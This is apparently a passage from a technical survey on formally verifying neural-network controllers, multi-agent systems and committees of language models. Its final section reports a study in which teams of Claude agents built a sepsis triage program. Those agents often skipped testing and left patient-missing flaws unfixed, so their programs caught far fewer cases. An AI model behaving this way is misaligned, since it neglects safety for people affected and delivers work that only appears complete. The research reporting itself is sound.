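Proofs about the separate networks can cover the switches if they establish the right property. Let $I$ be a set of system states that includes every starting state and no collision. Let $F(s,a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ after action $a$. If

$$F(s,N_i(s))\in I\quad\text{for every } s\in I \text{ and every network } N_i \text{ that can run in } s,$$

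then the system never leaves $I$, whatever order the networks run in. Such a set is called an invariant. A verifier can check the condition for one network at a time, and the guarantee has no time limit.

Finding the invariant is the difficult part. For a car following another, the invariant must include only states in which the following car can still brake in time. Requiring a positive distance between the cars is not enough, because a fast car one metre behind a slower one satisfies that condition and still crashes.

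Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, take such sets from control theory, which has already worked them out for many systems. They start from a control envelope, a rule already proved safe for unlimited time that permits several actions in each state, and verify that the network always chooses a permitted action. The conditions to be verified often contain products of variables, which standard verifiers do not accept, so their tool divides each query into linear ones without losing completeness. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and, for others, listed every region containing counterexamples.

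### Why bounds grow over time

Without an invariant, a verifier can compute step by step which states the system may reach. It starts from a set of initial states, bounds the controller's outputs over that set, applies the equations of motion, and uses the result as the next starting set. Any overestimate in one step therefore enlarges the starting set for the next.

If a controller outputs $u=-x/2$ and the system moves from $x$ to $x+u$, each step halves $x$, so a starting range of $-1$ to 1 shrinks to about $\pm0.001$ after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated, so the range it computes grows 1.5 times at each step and reaches about $\pm58$ after ten. A verifier that expresses $u$ in terms of $x$, for example with zonotopes, computes the range exactly in this example.

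Real controllers have unstable neurons, so even good methods add some error at every step. If each step adds an error $e$ and the analysis multiplies existing errors by $\lambda\neq1$, the total after $T$ steps is

$$e\,\frac{\lambda^T-1}{\lambda-1}.$$

For $\lambda=0.5$ this never exceeds $2e$. For $\lambda=1.1$ and 50 steps it is about $1{,}164\,e$.

Switching makes this worse. If the computed set includes states with different advisories, the verifier must follow each advisory separately, because each selects a different network. With nine advisories, there are up to 3.5 billion possible sequences over ten steps. Loose bounds can add sequences that the real system never follows.

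### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is a separate annual event for tools that verify neural controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, several of which contain more than one problem (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

| Tool | Problems reported | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
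| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The rows are not fully comparable. immrax models the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the correct answer. CORA's total includes a proof about balancing a pole on a cart, but the proof covers only 40 per cent of the required starting range in each of four dimensions, or under 3 per cent of the volume. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can grow over 500 steps.

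Only one of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, has more than one network in the same control loop. It advises an aircraft to climb or descend, using nine networks of 100 ReLUs each, one for each previous advisory. Three other benchmarks come with two or three controllers, but these are alternatives that the tools verify separately.

The three tools that attempted VerticalCAS settled every case they reported, each in under half a second. The difficulty was that neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports several controllers in a loop, so their developers wrote special code for this benchmark. Ensembles are in a similar position under VNN-LIB 1.0.

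The VerticalCAS proofs are also narrower than the original specification, which lets the pilot choose among several accelerations each second. The tools fixed the choice in advance, either to the middle value or to the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The second option may not be the worst case, because a different acceleration could lead to a different advisory, and so to a worse position several seconds later.

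No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons. The hardest benchmark was a spacecraft docking controller with 512 neurons, which no tool verified for the full starting range. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this mainly to its nonlinear safety condition, and report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Training also greatly affects verification time. CORA needed 412 seconds for a standard navigation controller and 2 seconds for one of the same size trained to be robust.

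### Perception and control

Many autonomous systems use one network to interpret camera images and another to choose actions. Assume-guarantee reasoning verifies them separately. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses triples $\langle A,M,P\rangle$, which mean that component $M$ satisfies property $P$ whenever assumption $A$ holds. The simplest rule combines two of them:

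$$\langle \text{true},M_2,A\rangle\ \text{ and }\ \langle A,M_1,P\rangle\ \Rightarrow\ \langle \text{true},M_1\parallel M_2,P\rangle .$$

Here $M_1\parallel M_2$ is the system in which both components run together.

Suppose a perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and a control network must brake whenever the true distance is 9 metres or less. A verifier first proves that the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres. It then proves that the control network brakes for every estimate up to 9.5 metres. The second query has a single input and involves no images. The total number of ReLU cases is also the sum of the two networks' counts, not their product.

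Verifying the networks separately loses precision, just as adding up separate bounds on ensemble members does. If the control network brakes only for estimates up to 9.2 metres, the second proof fails. The system may still be safe, because the perception network might never overestimate distances near 9 metres.

The proof about the perception network is usually the harder one, because it has to cover every image the camera could take at a given distance, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the disconnect between statements about the world and statements about a network's numerical inputs.

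One response is to train an image generator and join it to the controller, as *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does. The joined network has only a few inputs, such as the vehicle's position, so existing closed-loop methods can verify it. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

Another response is to check the assumptions while the system runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, write the conditions for a safety proof as a logical formula, monitor each condition, and combine the monitors' confidence levels. The combined confidence can warn that a proof may no longer apply, but the warning is itself probabilistic.

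A small verified network can also limit the damage from a large unverified one. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) deals with path-planning networks that have millions of neurons, too many for reachability methods for controllers, which handle only hundreds. It adds a small tracking controller that keeps the vehicle close to the planned path, and verifies the controller's behaviour instead of the planner's.

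### Several neural agents

When several neural agents share an environment, a verifier has to analyse all of them together. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes a 2020 method by Akintunde and colleagues for agents that combine neural perception with hand-written rules for choosing actions. The method encodes the system as a mixed-integer programme.

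Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended such proofs to agents with memory, whose recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next. In their multi-agent test, two or four agents move around a plane and try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and its network has two recurrent layers of eight neurons.

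The researchers checked whether the first agent eventually reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. They did not verify that the agents avoid collisions. Running time grew almost exponentially as they raised the time limit in the properties from 0 to 9 steps. Each step adds another copy of every network, so four agents add 64 recurrent neurons per step.

Even with one agent, verification time grew steeply with the number of steps. For a simulated lunar lander with 64 recurrent neurons, checking the angle after one step took at most 0.1 seconds, while checking it after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds. An earlier method had timed out beyond five steps. For a single agent balancing a pole, Hosseini and colleagues avoided this growth by finding an invariant, which proved that one controller keeps the pole up indefinitely.

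Proofs for larger groups of agents probably need to be built from local parts. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train certificates that depend only on an agent and its current neighbours, and reuse them in other systems with the same local structure. They tested this on groups of robots and lines of vehicles. Ensembles can't be divided this way, because every member reads the whole input and contributes to the same decision.

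### Committees of language models

Some developers use an ensemble of language models, a committee that judges the same text and takes a majority vote. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves the certificate-counting rule for committees with an odd number of members. The theorem applies to models of any size, but it assumes that more than half of them are individually robust and give the same verdict. Verifiers cannot yet check this assumption for full language models, and even if it holds, the shared verdict could be wrong.

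The thesis also uses Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual probability argument for voting, which assumes that members err independently and are each right more than half the time. Maloyan notes that the theorem concerns accuracy and does not establish robustness.

In his tests, attacks succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3 per cent against a committee of seven. Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable open model, so part of this large improvement may come from adding stronger members.

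Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If the errors of $n$ voters have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the committee is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they predicted share prices, so the three models counted as 1.03 voters. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, when independent errors would have given 64.9.

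Adding members to a committee may not reduce its error rate. *SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, proves that when each member has error rate $e$, the majority vote of some committees has an error rate of at least $\rho e$, however many members they have. This happens, for example, if all members copy a single answer with probability $\rho$ and otherwise answer independently. With $e=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the majority's error rate can't fall below 5 per cent.

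In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

### Teams of language models

Language models can also work in teams, dividing up a task and passing work to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both requirements. The researchers ran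 each setting about 30 times and measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. For the two least affected models, the gap was 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team, much as open-loop properties are a poor guide to whether aircraft collide.

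Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. The single agents' advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but only 4 after accounting for these three behaviours. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

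Letting the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

These results come from testing, and only on Claude models. Even if a failure never occurred in 30 runs, its true rate could be almost 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out the failure, a verifier would have to bound the behaviour of nine language models as they exchange text, edit shared files and run commands over many steps.
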